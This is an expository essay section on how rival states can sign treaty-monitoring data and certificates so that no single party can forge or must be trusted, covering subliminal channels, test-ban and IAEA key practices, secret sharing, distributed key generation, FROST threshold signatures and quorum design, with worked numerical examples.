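### Why a lone signer may fail to convince an outsider

Simmons wanted the evidence to persuade third parties as well as the inspector. The case for several signers rests largely on this aim, and it can be set out in four steps:

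1. Whoever can sign alone can forge.
2. Evidence that a party could have forged will not convince an outsider.
3. The treaty needs evidence that convinces outsiders.
4. Therefore no single party may hold the power to sign.

Anyone who can sign alone can also forge, almost by definition, because a signature looks the same whether the instrument or a cheat computed it. But if the instrument generates its own private key and never releases it, no government can sign alone. The outsider must then believe that the instrument's builder left no way to extract the key, so the power to forge has passed from the key holder to the builder.

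A forger also has to fit the forgery into the rest of the record. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) described a protocol for door switches, cameras and other treaty sensors in which each signed message includes a counter that goes up with every message. If the inspector forges message 5,012, the host can produce the real message 5,012. An outsider who sees valid signatures on two different messages with the same number knows that someone has misused the key, but can't tell which message is false unless they logged the original when it was sent.

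Outsiders rarely have only the signature to go on, so the claim about them is too strong. Seismic waves cross borders, and data showing an explosion that no other station recorded will look suspicious whoever signed it. Outsiders have much less to check with an AI chip, because no instrument in a neighbouring country detects which program it ran. An outsider may also trust the inspector for other reasons, such as a long record of honest reports. But the signature adds little for an outsider who distrusts whoever made it.

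Simmons's *Authentication codes that permit arbitration* (1987) offers a mathematical way to settle such disputes. It constructs codes that let a designated arbiter decide, with some probability of error, whether the sender or the receiver cheated. Both sides have to trust the arbiter unconditionally, which two rivals may find as hard as trusting each other. Later codes divide the role among several arbiters, none of whom has to be trusted unconditionally, but the parties have to exchange far more secret material beforehand.

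Only some treaties require evidence that convinces outsiders. An inspector knows whether it has forged anything, so it can rely on its own evidence when making decisions, including a decision to withdraw. An ordinary public-key signature may therefore be enough for a strictly bilateral agreement. But a government that wants sanctions, or wants its allies to act with it, has to persuade others. The host also benefits from evidence that its rival could not have made alone, because it protects the host against a false accusation.

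Where outsiders matter and have little else to go on, the conclusion holds, and nobody should be able to sign alone.

The drawback is that anyone whose signature is required can withhold it. This matters little for a seismometer, because the host could always stop the data by cutting the cable, and the inspector would notice that it had stopped.

### Hidden bits in a signature

The United States discovered another problem with signatures when it was preparing to be the host. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) reports that in 1978 the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge. Simmons realised that such signatures could carry hidden information.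 Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, and the protocol had to keep the missiles' locations secret.

According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the United States never used the scheme, and Simmons attributed this to its high cost rather than to the flaw he had found. Some details of the attack remain unclear, and the post asks readers for help in understanding it.

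Simmons called the hidden path a subliminal channel. It can exist whenever a message has more than one valid signature. If there are two, the instrument can send one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. The host reads the message, checks the signature and finds nothing wrong, while the inspector receives a secret bit with every reading.

Some signature schemes offer far more room than one bit. In the scheme published by Taher ElGamal in the 1980s, the parties agree on a prime number *p* and a base *w*. The instrument has a private key *u*, and its public key *k* is the remainder when *w*ᵘ is divided by *p*. To sign a message *m*, the instrument picks a random number *r* that has no factor in common with *p* − 1. It then computes two numbers:

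- *x*, the remainder when *w*ʳ is divided by *p*;
- *y*, chosen so that *ux* + *ry* equals *m*, give or take a multiple of *p* − 1.

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). Anyone can check it by confirming that *w*ᵐ and *k*ˣ × *x*ʸ leave the same remainder when divided by *p*.

Take *p* = 23, *w* = 5 and *u* = 7, which gives *k* = 17, and let the seismic reading be 10. The instrument uses *r* = 9, a code prearranged with the inspector to mean "tanks on the road", instead of picking *r* at random.

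1. The instrument computes *x* = 11, the remainder when 5⁹ is divided by 23.
2. It finds *y* = 17, because 7 × 11 + 9 × 17 = 230, which is 10 plus ten times 22.
3. The host checks the signature (11, 17). Both 5¹⁰ and 17¹¹ × 11¹⁷ leave the remainder 9, so the host lets the message through.
4. The inspector, who knows that *u* is 7, looks for the *r* that makes 7 × 11 + 17*r* equal to 10, give or take a multiple of 22, and recovers 9.

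If the instrument had used 13 instead, the signature on the same reading would have been (21, 3), which is equally valid. The host could try all ten permissible values of *r* in this small example, but it could not try them all with numbers of realistic size. Simmons calculated that the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

To read the hidden message this way, the inspector needs the instrument's private key, which would also let it forge signatures. An inspector who supplied the instrument may well have kept a copy. If the inspector has no copy, the instrument can still send a message more slowly, by making signatures until one ends in the intended bits. Sending three bits this way takes eight attempts on average.

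### Taking away the choice

One remedy is to make signing deterministic by having the instrument derive *r* from the message and the private key with a fixed formula, leaving no room to hide information in *r*. But the host cannot check that the instrument followed the formula without having the private key, and a signature whose *r* hides information still passes the usual test.

A scheme in which each message has only one valid signature is safer. RSA, an older public-key scheme, can work this way. The host must still make sure that the key is what it appears to be, because Simmons built his earliest subliminal channels on ciphers doctored so that several encrypted messages decrypted to the same text under one public key.

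The other remedy is to let the host help choose the random number. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed a procedure in which the host acts as an "active warden", who takes part in the exchange as well as reading it. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. The instrument picks a number and sends the host a commitment, an encrypted version that hides the number but prevents the instrument from changing it later.
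2. The host picks a truly random number and sends it to the instrument.
3. The instrument multiplies the two numbers and uses the product in its signature.
4. The instrument reveals its original number. The host checks the commitment and the signature, and forwards the message only if both are correct.

The instrument had to commit to its own number before it received the host's, so it cannot control the product. The host never learns the private key, so it cannot forge signatures. Desmedt designed this procedure for a signature scheme in which the random numbers may become public. Using it unchanged with ElGamal's scheme would be disastrous, because there anyone who learns *r* can usually work out the private key.

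The procedure requires a live exchange with the host for every signature, and Desmedt conceded that it was less practical than a companion method that only authenticates messages. That method convinces the receiver at the time but leaves no lasting proof, so it would not help an inspector who later had to persuade an outsider.

Data can also be hidden outside the random number. The inspector could choose a public key that encodes something, though a key that stays constant cannot carry much. The instrument could signal a single bit by breaking off the exchange, but the host would see this. The time at which a message is sent can also carry information. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, nacicankaya cites a maximum of 81,913 hidden bits per second from packet timing on a one-gigabit link, or about one bit per packet. A host can suppress most of this by storing the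 messages and forwarding them on its own schedule.

Hidden information is harder to rule out in the reading itself. Simmons's host checks that a message hides nothing by comparing it with the contents it expected. For seismic data, the host would need its own seismometer next to the inspector's, and the two readings would never match exactly. The inspector's instrument could presumably carry a few hidden bits in that noise, and even a perfect signature scheme would authenticate them.

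### How test-ban stations sign

The closest counterpart to Simmons's buried seismometers is the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network that monitors the ground, oceans and air for nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna oversees it, but under the treaty the states that host the stations own and operate them. Many governments receive the data, and if they all shared one secret key, any of them could forge data. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* therefore recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations, and Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* proposed a public-key system for managing the keys.

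Signing takes place as close to the sensor as possible. Güralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual* describes a digitiser, the device that turns the sensor's signal into numbers, with a cryptographic card that generates the key pair and holds the private key in hardware. The card signs a hash of each block of data, and the digitiser attaches the signature before transmission.

To check the signature, the receiver has to know which public key belongs to which station. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes how an international monitoring organisation worked on this problem from 1999. The paper does not name the organisation, but the worldwide network of atmospheric, underwater and underground sensors strongly suggests the CTBTO. The system's designers considered splitting the signing keys among several states, first at the stations and then at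 the certificate authority, the service that signs certificates for the stations' keys. They dropped the idea for the stations because it would have complicated operations. For the certificate authority, researchers had found weaknesses in existing methods, and no practical method worked with the Digital Signature Standard (DSS), which many member states preferred.

They settled on a procedure in which several people must approve each certificate:

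1. A team at the station generates the key pair in front of observers.
2. The observers send the public key to the key management centre in messages that they sign themselves.
3. Authorised officers at the centre check the observers' signatures. A minimum number of the officers must approve the request.
4. The certificate authority issues the certificate, and data centres use it to check the station's data.

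The officers' approvals are an administrative rule. The certificate authority still signs with a single key, and whoever holds that key could presumably bypass the approvals. Crawford and Chadwick relied on the number of people, stations and sensor types involved to make such a fraud difficult. They reported that between a quarter and a third of the stations had signatures when they wrote. They also found that even users who understood the system disliked the work it caused.

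The choice of DSS made it possible to hide messages in the signatures. Governments preferred DSS to RSA because DSS keys could in principle only sign, and they did not want to spread encryption technology around the world. But DSS, which is related to ElGamal's scheme, uses a fresh random number for every signature. The organisation reserved 40 bytes per block of data for the signature, and up to 20 of them could carry a hidden message to someone with the station's private key. A station that signed a block every ten seconds could leak about 170 kilobytes a day. This would require a doctored signing card and a copied key, and Crawford and Chadwick's account gives no sign that anyone attempted it.

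Station work still follows much the same routine. In April 2026 the CTBTO held a three-day course for the people who manage station keys, announced in its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*. According to the agenda, they learned to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them on digitisers from several manufacturers. Because host states operate the stations, trust in the signatures depends largely on whether anyone independent watches when an operator generates a key. An operator who kept a copy of the private key could sign false data showing no unusual activity whenever the state needed it.

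### How the IAEA shares equipment and data

The IAEA has a different reason to share equipment. Its safeguards agreements require it to make full use of each state's own nuclear accounting system and to avoid unnecessary duplication, and modern plants are too automated and crowded for two sets of instruments. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) sets out the agency's conditions. A deputy director general must approve each arrangement. The equipment stays under the agency's seals or common seals, and the other party may open it only when the agency is present. Only the agency may approve and install software updates.

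The agency assumes that the adversary has the resources of a state and knows everything about the system except the passwords and the secret or private keys. Such an adversary can obtain a copy of the equipment to practise on and make exact counterfeits of a damaged enclosure. The data therefore have to be authenticated before they reach any point where the adversary could change them.

The IAEA's policy on data access is almost the reverse of what Simmons's host demanded. The agency generally avoids sharing data, although nearly every joint arrangement involves some. It holds back its measurements until the plant operator has declared how much material is present, because every measurement has some error. If the agency's instrument showed 99 kilograms for a container that really held 100, an operator who saw the result first could declare 99 and keep the extra kilogram. The agency also treats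 any unencrypted data that leave a tamper-indicating enclosure as shared, so it has to encrypt whatever it wants to keep private, which a host that feared espionage above all would find hard to accept.

In Europe, the IAEA works with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. *The Security Plan for the joint EURATOM/IAEA Remote Monitoring Network* (2014) describes cameras, electronic seals and measuring devices in all the larger civil nuclear facilities. The joint networks are generally isolated from the operators' computers, and a growing number of sites send their data out daily. Both inspectorates can use the same evidence, and the plant operator has no part in producing it.

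When the IAEA alone controls the keys, a suspicious outsider has to trust the agency, and no signature can remove that need, so the agency guards its independence. Frustrated partners often ask why the IAEA does not trust them, Tolk and Zendel report. Tolk and Zendel answer that the trust these partners want would in many cases let them alter the equipment or the data. Partners also ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the agency's equipment. Tolk and Zendel write that the only valid answer is "I don't know" unless the equipment and its data have adequate safeguards.

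## Splitting a signing key so that no state holds it

The designers of the test-ban network had no practical way to split a signing key among states. Cryptographers now have several methods, though the simplest do not work with DSS. Each state holds a share of the private key, and a large enough group of states, a quorum, can sign by combining calculations that each makes on its own share, so the whole key never exists in one place. Anyone can check the resulting threshold signature with a single public key.

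Splitting is suited to important keys that are rarely used, such as root keys and firmware-signing keys. A device key has to stay inside its chip because the chip must be able to attest without prior approval from two governments.

### Shares of a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir used geometry instead. Two points determine a straight line, while any number of lines pass through a single point. A dealer can therefore hide a number as the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis and give each person one other point on the line.

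The scheme uses whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number. For example, with the prime 17 and the secret 5, the dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*. The first holder receives *f*(1) = 8, the second *f*(2) = 11 and the third *f*(3) = 14.

The first and third holders can recover the secret together. The line through their shares rises by 6 between *x* = 1 and *x* = 3, or 3 per step, so its value at *x* = 0 is 8 − 3 = 5. They can also multiply each share by a weight that depends only on which holders take part, and add the results. The weights for holders 1 and 3 are 3/2 and −1/2. Modulo 17, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 leaves the remainder 1, so the weights become 10 and 8. Then 10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192, which leaves the remainder 5 when divided by 17.

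The first holder knows only that the line has height 8 at *x* = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8; if 1, it would be 7; and if 16, it would be 9. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely no matter how much computing power the holder has. For a quorum of *k* holders, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, and any *k* − 1 shares reveal nothing about the secret for the same reason.

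Shamir recommended his scheme for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", which describes treaty rivals well. His example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Three executives insert magnetic cards into a machine, which rebuilds the key from their shares, signs the cheque and destroys the key.

Two rivals could not use the scheme as it stands, because the dealer knows the secret and could sign alone at any time afterwards. The signing machine is also a problem because it briefly holds the whole key. Shamir pointed out that the machine stores no secrets between uses and so needs no protection against inspection. But if one state had altered the machine to keep a copy, that state would have the key from the first signature onwards. A and B would again have to trust a jointly used device that might contain a hidden switch.

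### Generating a key without a dealer

A dealer can also cheat by handing out points that do not lie on one line. Holders 1 and 2 would then recover one key and holders 2 and 3 another, and nobody would notice until they tried to use the keys. Paul Feldman's 1987 scheme for verifiable secret sharing lets the holders check their shares when they receive them.

The dealer publishes the secret and the slope in disguise, as powers of a fixed number. If the prime for the shares is 17, the dealer can use powers of 8 and keep only the remainder after division by 103, because these remainders repeat every 17 powers. For the secret, 5, the dealer publishes 14, the remainder of 8⁵. For the slope, 3, the dealer publishes 100, the remainder of 8³. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can feasibly work back from the remainders to the exponents. But the second holder, whose share should be 5 + 3 × 2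 = 11, can check that 8¹¹ and 14 × 100 × 100 both leave a remainder of 23. If the dealer had sent 12 instead, the holder would have found 81 rather than 23 and complained.

Keeping the key secret now depends on how hard it is to recover an exponent from the result, whereas Shamir's original scheme was secure against unlimited computing power. This doesn't weaken a signature scheme, because 14 is the public key for the private key 5, and the signers have to publish it anyway.

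Feldman's dealer still knows the secret. In 1991 Torben Pedersen removed the need for a single dealer by having every participant act as one. In his scheme, A, B and a third state, C, would each choose a random line, send the other two their points on it, and publish the disguised values.

| | Secret line | Point for A (*x* = 1) | Point for B (*x* = 2) | Point for C (*x* = 3) | Published constant |
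|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 7*x* | 9 | 16 | 6 | 8² → 64 |
| B | 11 + 4*x* | 15 | 2 | 6 | 8¹¹ → 23 |
| C | 9 + 9*x* | 1 | 10 | 2 | 8⁹ → 76 |
| Joint key | 5 + 3*x* | 8 | 11 | 14 | 64 × 23 × 76 → 14 |

Each state adds up the points in its own column. The sums are 8, 11 and 14, the same shares as before, but this time nobody has ever known that the secret is 5. Anyone can multiply the published constants to get the public key, 14.

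### The advantage of moving last

Pedersen's protocol gives an advantage to whoever moves last. If B waits until A and C have published their constants, it can try one line after another and publish the one that produces the public key it likes best. About a thousand attempts would let it fix ten bits of the key. Making everyone publish at the same moment only partly solves this, because B can still get itself disqualified, for example by sending A a bad share and refusing to correct it. B compares the key with its contribution, 14, to the key without it, 23, and gets itself disqualified if it prefers the second. If B wants an even public key, having two candidates raises its chance from 1 in 2 to 3 in 4.

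*Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk, 2007) showed that an attacker who controls a few participants can bias the key in this way, and proposed a replacement that guarantees a uniformly random key. The participants first share their secret numbers under commitments that reveal nothing about the eventual public key, and settle who is taking part. They publish their constants only after that. If B refuses to publish, the others pool their shares of B's number and publish the constant for it, so B cannot change the key by dropping out.

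The replacement requires more communication, and rivals may not need it. B cannot work out the private key by biasing the public one, and Gennaro and colleagues proved that Pedersen's protocol is good enough for a threshold version of Schnorr's signature scheme. A government might still prefer the uniform version, if only to avoid a dispute years later over a key that its rival had biased.

A worse attack is possible when there are only two states. A publishes 64. B wants the joint public key to be 93, because it knows the matching private key, 10. B divides 93 by 64, modulo 103, and publishes the result, 61, as its own constant. The product of the two constants is 93, so B can sign alone while A believes it holds half the key. With three states and a quorum of two, the checks on the shares prevent this, because B would have to send two honest recipients consistent points on a line, which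 it cannot do without knowing the line. With only one honest recipient, B can make up a point that passes the check. Each state should therefore have to prove that it knows the secret number behind its constant, without revealing the number. Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg included such a proof in the key generation for FROST, their 2020 threshold signature scheme.

Two states on their own cannot guarantee both that the key is unbiased and that it gets created. Katz, in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation*, finds that most distributed key generation protocols let a single corrupt participant either bias the key or prevent its creation. Protocols that prevent both need an honest majority, which two rivals have only if both are honest. Katz also proves that no protocol with a single round of messages can avoid bias. The power to block key generation is less worrying than it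 sounds, because no chip depends on the key yet and a state that refuses to finish has in effect refused the treaty.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

Shares are of little use if the holders have to reassemble the key whenever they sign. Claus-Peter Schnorr's signature scheme avoids this because it combines its secrets only by addition. With a private key *s* and a public key *P*, one signer would proceed as follows:

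1. Pick a random number *r* and compute *R* = 8ʳ.
2. Hash *R*, *P* and the message together to get a number *c*, called the challenge.
3. Compute *z* = *r* + *cs*. The signature is the pair (*R*, *z*).

Anyone can check the signature by confirming that 8ᶻ equals *R* × *P*ᶜ. ElGamal's scheme and its relative DSS, by contrast, involve dividing by the secret random number, so the signers would have to multiply one shared secret by another. Multiplication is much harder to do in pieces than addition, which probably explains some of the trouble the test-ban designers had.

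Suppose A and C want to sign with the shares they generated earlier, *s*₁ = 8 and *s*₃ = 14. The weights for holders 1 and 3 are *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₃ = 8.

1. A picks *r*₁ = 4 and publishes 8⁴, which leaves 79. C picks *r*₃ = 6 and publishes 8⁶, which leaves 9.
2. Both multiply these numbers and get *R* = 93. They hash *R* with the public key and the message. Say the challenge is *c* = 2.
3. Each computes a partial signature, *z*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *cw*ᵢ*s*ᵢ. A gets 4 + 2 × 10 × 8, which leaves 11, and C gets 6 + 2 × 8 × 14, which leaves 9.
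4. They add the partial signatures:

*z*₁ + *z*₃ = (*r*₁ + *r*₃) + *c*(*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₃*s*₃) = *r* + *cs*.

The weighted shares in the sum add up to the private key, although nobody has computed the key itself. Here *z* is 11 + 9, which leaves a remainder of 3, so the signature is (93, 3). To check it, a third state computes 8³ and 93 × 14², which both leave a remainder of 100.

C sees A's partial signature, 11, but cannot extract A's share from it without knowing *r*₁. A must never use the same *r*₁ twice, because C could then subtract one partial signature from the other, which would cancel *r*₁ and expose the share.

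The main attraction for rivals is that they do not have to share a signing machine. A can compute its partial signatures on a computer that its own engineers built and keep under guard at home, and B can do the same. Neither has to authenticate the other's computer, because a bad partial signature only makes the combined signature invalid. Each state still has to make sure that its own computer shows its officials the document they are actually signing.

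### What FROST adds

The simple procedure is unsafe if the states run many signing sessions at once. C could open many sessions with A, all on harmless messages, and wait until A had published its random value for each. C would then choose its own random values so that A's partial signatures combined into a valid signature on a message A had never seen. Crites and Stewart write in *A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* that a fast version of this older attack works with roughly 180 simultaneous sessions. A treaty body that had to certify 10,000 chips might well run that many at once to save time.

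FROST blocks the attack by giving each signer two random numbers instead of one. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, set it out in full as RFC 9591, one of the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish specifications. In the first round, signer *i* picks *d*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ and publishes them in disguise. In the second, the signers receive the message and the full list of published values. They hash these together with the public key and each signer's number to get a "binding factor" *b*ᵢ for every signer. The partial signature becomes

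*z*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*e*ᵢ + *cw*ᵢ*s*ᵢ,

and the signature is again the sum of the partial signatures.

In effect, *d*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*e*ᵢ replaces *r*ᵢ. If C changes the message or its own published values in any session, all the binding factors change unpredictably, and so does A's effective random number. C can no longer treat A's random values as fixed and search for a combination that fits them.

Signers can complete the first round before they know the message, so signing it then takes only one exchange. A coordinator usually relays messages between the signers and adds up the partial signatures, but it holds no share and cannot forge a signature. Two versions of FROST produce signatures that work with ordinary software for two common schemes, Ed25519 and Ed448. A checking device that already supports one of these schemes needs no change, and it cannot distinguish a joint signature from one made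 by a single signer.

Connolly and colleagues leave key generation out of the FROST specification, except for an appendix on how a trusted dealer would do it. Rivals have to avoid relying on such a dealer. Connolly and colleagues also say that the document is not a standard. Two governments adopting FROST would have to agree on a key-generation protocol themselves.

FROST signatures may also carry hidden bits of the kind that worried Simmons. Signers cannot prevent this by deriving their random numbers with a fixed formula, because in FROST that would let an attacker recover the key. Suppose B's agents have doctored the computer in A's signing office. If that computer publishes its values last, it can keep trying new ones until *R* ends in ten chosen bits, and so leak a 256-bit share in 26 valid signatures. The signers could make this much harder by exchanging hashes of their values before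 revealing them, but this would add another round.

### When one signer is hostile

Once the coordinator has chosen the signers for a session, each must complete it honestly. A hostile signer can block the signature by sending a bad partial signature or none.

The coordinator can identify a state that sends a bad partial signature by checking each one against the public counterpart of the signer's share, which everybody knows (for C's share of 14 it is 8¹⁴, which leaves a remainder of 34). The messages have to travel over authenticated channels, or the culprit could claim that someone else had sent the bad number in its name. Silence is much weaker evidence, because a silent state may be obstructing the treaty or may have a broken cable. FROST has no means of identifying a silent signer and leaves that to the application.

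Connolly and colleagues suggest excluding a misbehaving participant from later sessions. This works for a company with a spare server, and for a treaty in which any two of three states can sign. It doesn't work if the treaty requires both A and B to sign, since excluding either of them ends all signing. Choosing how many signers to require is therefore a political decision about which states may block the others, and FROST only enforces that choice.

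If enough honest signers remain, the ROAST protocol lets them finish without long delays despite disruptive participants. *ROAST* (Ruffing, Ronge and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a simple wrapper around schemes such as FROST. The coordinator keeps opening new sessions and invites only signers who have answered every request so far, so a signer who goes silent can spoil only one session. With five share-holders and a quorum of three, a signature is possible only if at most two are disruptive, so signing succeeds by the third session at the latest.

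Security proofs for these schemes usually assume that the attacker decides in advance which signers to corrupt. An intelligence service is more likely to recruit them one at a time, as opportunities arise. Crites and Stewart showed that such an attacker could defeat FROST and many related schemes if a particular mathematical problem is easy, and nobody yet knows whether it is. In companion work, Katz, Komlo and others proved FROST secure against this attacker up to half the usual number of corrupted signers, and up to the full number if a related problem is hard. This uncertainty is probably minor for a treaty with a handful of share-holders. Five share-holders form only ten pairs, so an attacker who waits before choosing which two to corrupt gains little over one who guesses at the start.

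### A threshold signature or a list of signatures

Instead of splitting a key, A and B could simply each keep an ordinary private key, and the treaty could count a certificate as valid only if both have signed it. Simmons's chain of separate signing units did much the same.

| | Threshold signature | List of separate signatures |
|---|---|---|
| What the checking device stores | One public key, which stays the same when share-holders change | Every signer's public key and the rule for how many must sign |
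| What an outsider sees | A quorum signed | Which states signed |
| How the states sign | Together, in an exchange of messages | Separately, whenever each is ready |
| Software and algorithms | All signers follow the same protocol and algorithm | Each state can choose its own |
| If someone breaks one algorithm | The joint key is lost | Signatures made with other algorithms still protect the certificate |

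The two methods are equally strong against forgery by a single state and equally open to obstruction.

Whether to hide the signers depends on the purpose. ROAST came out of research on Bitcoin, and Ruffing, Jin and Nick explain in a blog post also titled *ROAST* that they want joint payments to look like ordinary ones so that outsiders find them harder to trace. Treaty partners usually want to know who signed. Suppose any two of A, B and C can sign, and A and C certify a chip that does not exist. With separate signatures, the certificate shows who signed. With a threshold signature, B needs records of the signing session to show that it took no part, and A and C have no reason to keep them. A small state in C's position might still welcome the anonymity if it feared retaliation for siding with one rival.

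Independent software is a strong argument for the list. A and B could write their signing programs in different languages, each using an algorithm that its own cryptographers trust, and a mistake in one program would not affect the other. With a threshold signature, the states can still write separate programs, but all of the programs must follow the same protocol, so a flaw in the protocol affects every state.

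Rivals need a joint secret mainly when they cannot change how signatures are checked. A chip already in use may have start-up code, fixed in the silicon, that accepts firmware signed with one particular kind of key and cannot check for two signatures out of three. Such a chip can accept a threshold signature as an ordinary one, provided that it holds the committee's public key and the signature scheme allows the signing key to be split. A joint secret is also useful if the committee's membership may change during the life of devices whose stored keys cannot be changed. It is useful for decryption too, if the parties want to encrypt a file so that any three of five can open it, because a list of signatures cannot keep a file secret. If A and B are still designing the device that checks the certificates, and only want to prevent each other from signing alone, a list of signatures is enough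 and less can go wrong with it.

### Changing the shares and keeping the key

A root key may have to last for decades, which gives a spy time to steal one share this year and another in ten years. Shamir saw that the holders can defeat this by switching to a new line that crosses the vertical axis at the same height, which changes the shares but not the secret.

Suppose the holders add the line 6*x*, which is 0 at *x* = 0. The first holder adds 6 to its share, the second adds 12, and the third adds 18, which is 1 modulo 17. The shares 8, 11 and 14 become 14, 6 and 15, and the joint line becomes 5 + 9*x*. The private key is still 5 and the public key is still 14, so no chip needs an update. A spy who stole the first holder's old share, 8, and now steals the third holder's new share, 15, gets 10 × 8 + 8 × 15 = 200, which is 13 modulo 17 and therefore the wrong key.

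No dealer is needed. As in key generation, each state contributes its own random line, this time through zero, and the others check that its published constant is 8⁰, or 1. One honest state's random slope is enough to make the new shares unpredictable to everyone else.

The holders can use the same idea to replace a lost share or give one to a new member. But everyone has to destroy their old shares, and nobody can prove that they did. Shamir noted that a departing executive's share is gone only when even that executive can't access it. If A and C secretly keep their old shares, 8 and 14, those two numbers will still yield 5 however often the group refreshes. Refreshing therefore protects honest states against thieves who never hold a full quorum of shares from the same period. The only remedy against a former quorum that colludes is a new public key, which every checking device then has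 to accept.

### Standards, and the quantum computer

A public standard would be valuable because each rival suspects the other's recommendations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is slowly working towards one. In March 2025 NIST (2025) asked for comments on the second draft of a call for threshold schemes, and in January 2026 issued the final version. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, present the call as a way to collect reference material for public analysis, which will inform later recommendations. Each submission must include a specification, open-source code and an account of tests. NIST also asks for proofs of security against participants who actively cheat, and for schemes whose signatures can pass an ordinary check for the standard they imitate.

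So far the teams have mostly presented plans. NIST lists 60 entries from three rounds of previews, which ended in October 2026, though many are for encryption or other tools rather than signatures. The entries include FROST and several other ways to split a Schnorr signature. By November NIST had not confirmed the deadlines for complete submissions. NIST also lists a separate set of its notes on threshold Schnorr signatures, which has been a draft since August 2022.

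The call also covers signatures that should withstand a quantum computer. A large enough quantum computer could compute the private key 5 from the public key 14, even with numbers of realistic size. Splitting the key would not prevent this, because the attacker would not need any of the shares. A root key built into hardware is hard to replace, so rivals have reason to want a quantum-resistant scheme from the start.

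NIST has standardised ordinary, single-signer schemes of this type. The most obvious candidate for splitting is ML-DSA, whose main equation resembles Schnorr's *z* = *r* + *cs*. But ML-DSA works with lists of small numbers, and its security depends on their staying small. Shamir's shares of a small number are usually large, and so are the weights used to combine them. An ML-DSA signer also discards any attempt in which *z* is too large, because publishing it would leak information about the key. A group of signers has to make that decision together without revealing the discarded values to one another.

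Three preview entries, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, are for threshold ML-DSA. PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* lists a talk on Mithril whose title describes its approach as secret sharing with "short shares", which addresses the problem of size. The teams behind Mithril and TALUS have told NIST that patents or pending patents may apply, so a government might have to ask a firm in its rival's country for a licence. Other entries split keys for FALCON, which NIST is still standardising, or for schemes designed to make splitting easy. Those schemes might be simpler for the signers, but a chip that checks only standardised signatures would reject their signatures.

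Hash-based signatures require the fewest assumptions because they need only a secure hash function. This also makes them awkward to split, since a hash function has no convenient arithmetic for adding partial signatures into a whole one. Two entries, Haystack and TALH, try to split them.

Two states that signed a treaty at the end of 2026 could therefore build a FROST system from a detailed public specification, but a quantum computer might one day break it. For a quantum-resistant threshold signature, they would have to rely on a proposal that has barely begun public review. They could instead each sign separately with ML-DSA or a hash-based scheme, using finished standards, as long as the checking device can be made to require both signatures.

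## Choosing the quorum: who can forge and who can block

A and B can divide a key into any number of shares and require any number of them for a signature. In every arrangement, B can block every signature if and only if the other share-holders cannot sign without B.

If the other share-holders can produce a signature without B, they can override B, and B's refusal blocks nothing. If they cannot, every signature needs B, so B can block any signature by refusing. B is therefore protected from being overridden exactly when B has a veto. If A and B both insist on that protection, each must accept the other's veto.

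Suppose there are *n* shares, a signature requires *k* of them, and B holds *b*. The others hold *n* − *b* shares, so they can sign without B if *n* − *b* is at least *k*. B therefore has a veto exactly when *b* is greater than *n* − *k*. Because this argument relies only on counting shares, it holds whatever cryptography is used.

### Five shares

Suppose that A holds two shares, B holds two, and a neutral party, N, holds one.

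| Shares needed (*k*) | Who can sign | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A alone or B alone | Nobody |
| 3 | Any two of A, B and N | Nobody |
| 4 | A and B together | A or B |
| 5 | Only all three together | A, B or N |

With *k* = 3, neither rival can forge a signature or obstruct alone. But A and N can sign against B, and N settles every dispute. Both rivals have to trust N not to join the other in a forgery, to sign when one of them obstructs without good reason, and to withstand whatever pressure a large state can put on it.

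With *k* = 4, A and N together are one share short of a forgery, so B is safe from them. But A and B can now each block every signature. A and B hold four shares between them, so they don't need N's share for an ordinary signature. It is useful as a spare if one of the rivals loses a share. It is also a small danger, because if A stole one of B's shares, N could supply the last one A needed for a forgery. Without N's share, A would have to steal both of B's.

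With *k* = 5, N has a veto as well. A and B no longer have to worry that N will help with a forgery, since each can prevent one by withholding its own shares. Instead they have to trust N not to obstruct, sell its consent, or lose its share.

Ingemarsson and Simmons (1991), in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, start by assuming that no participant trusts any other. They observe that anyone who accepts a two-out-of-three scheme must trust the other two to act only when they should. Their procedure begins with a scheme that needs everyone's consent. Each participant can then give up as much of its veto as it likes by dividing its secret number among others it trusts to act for it.

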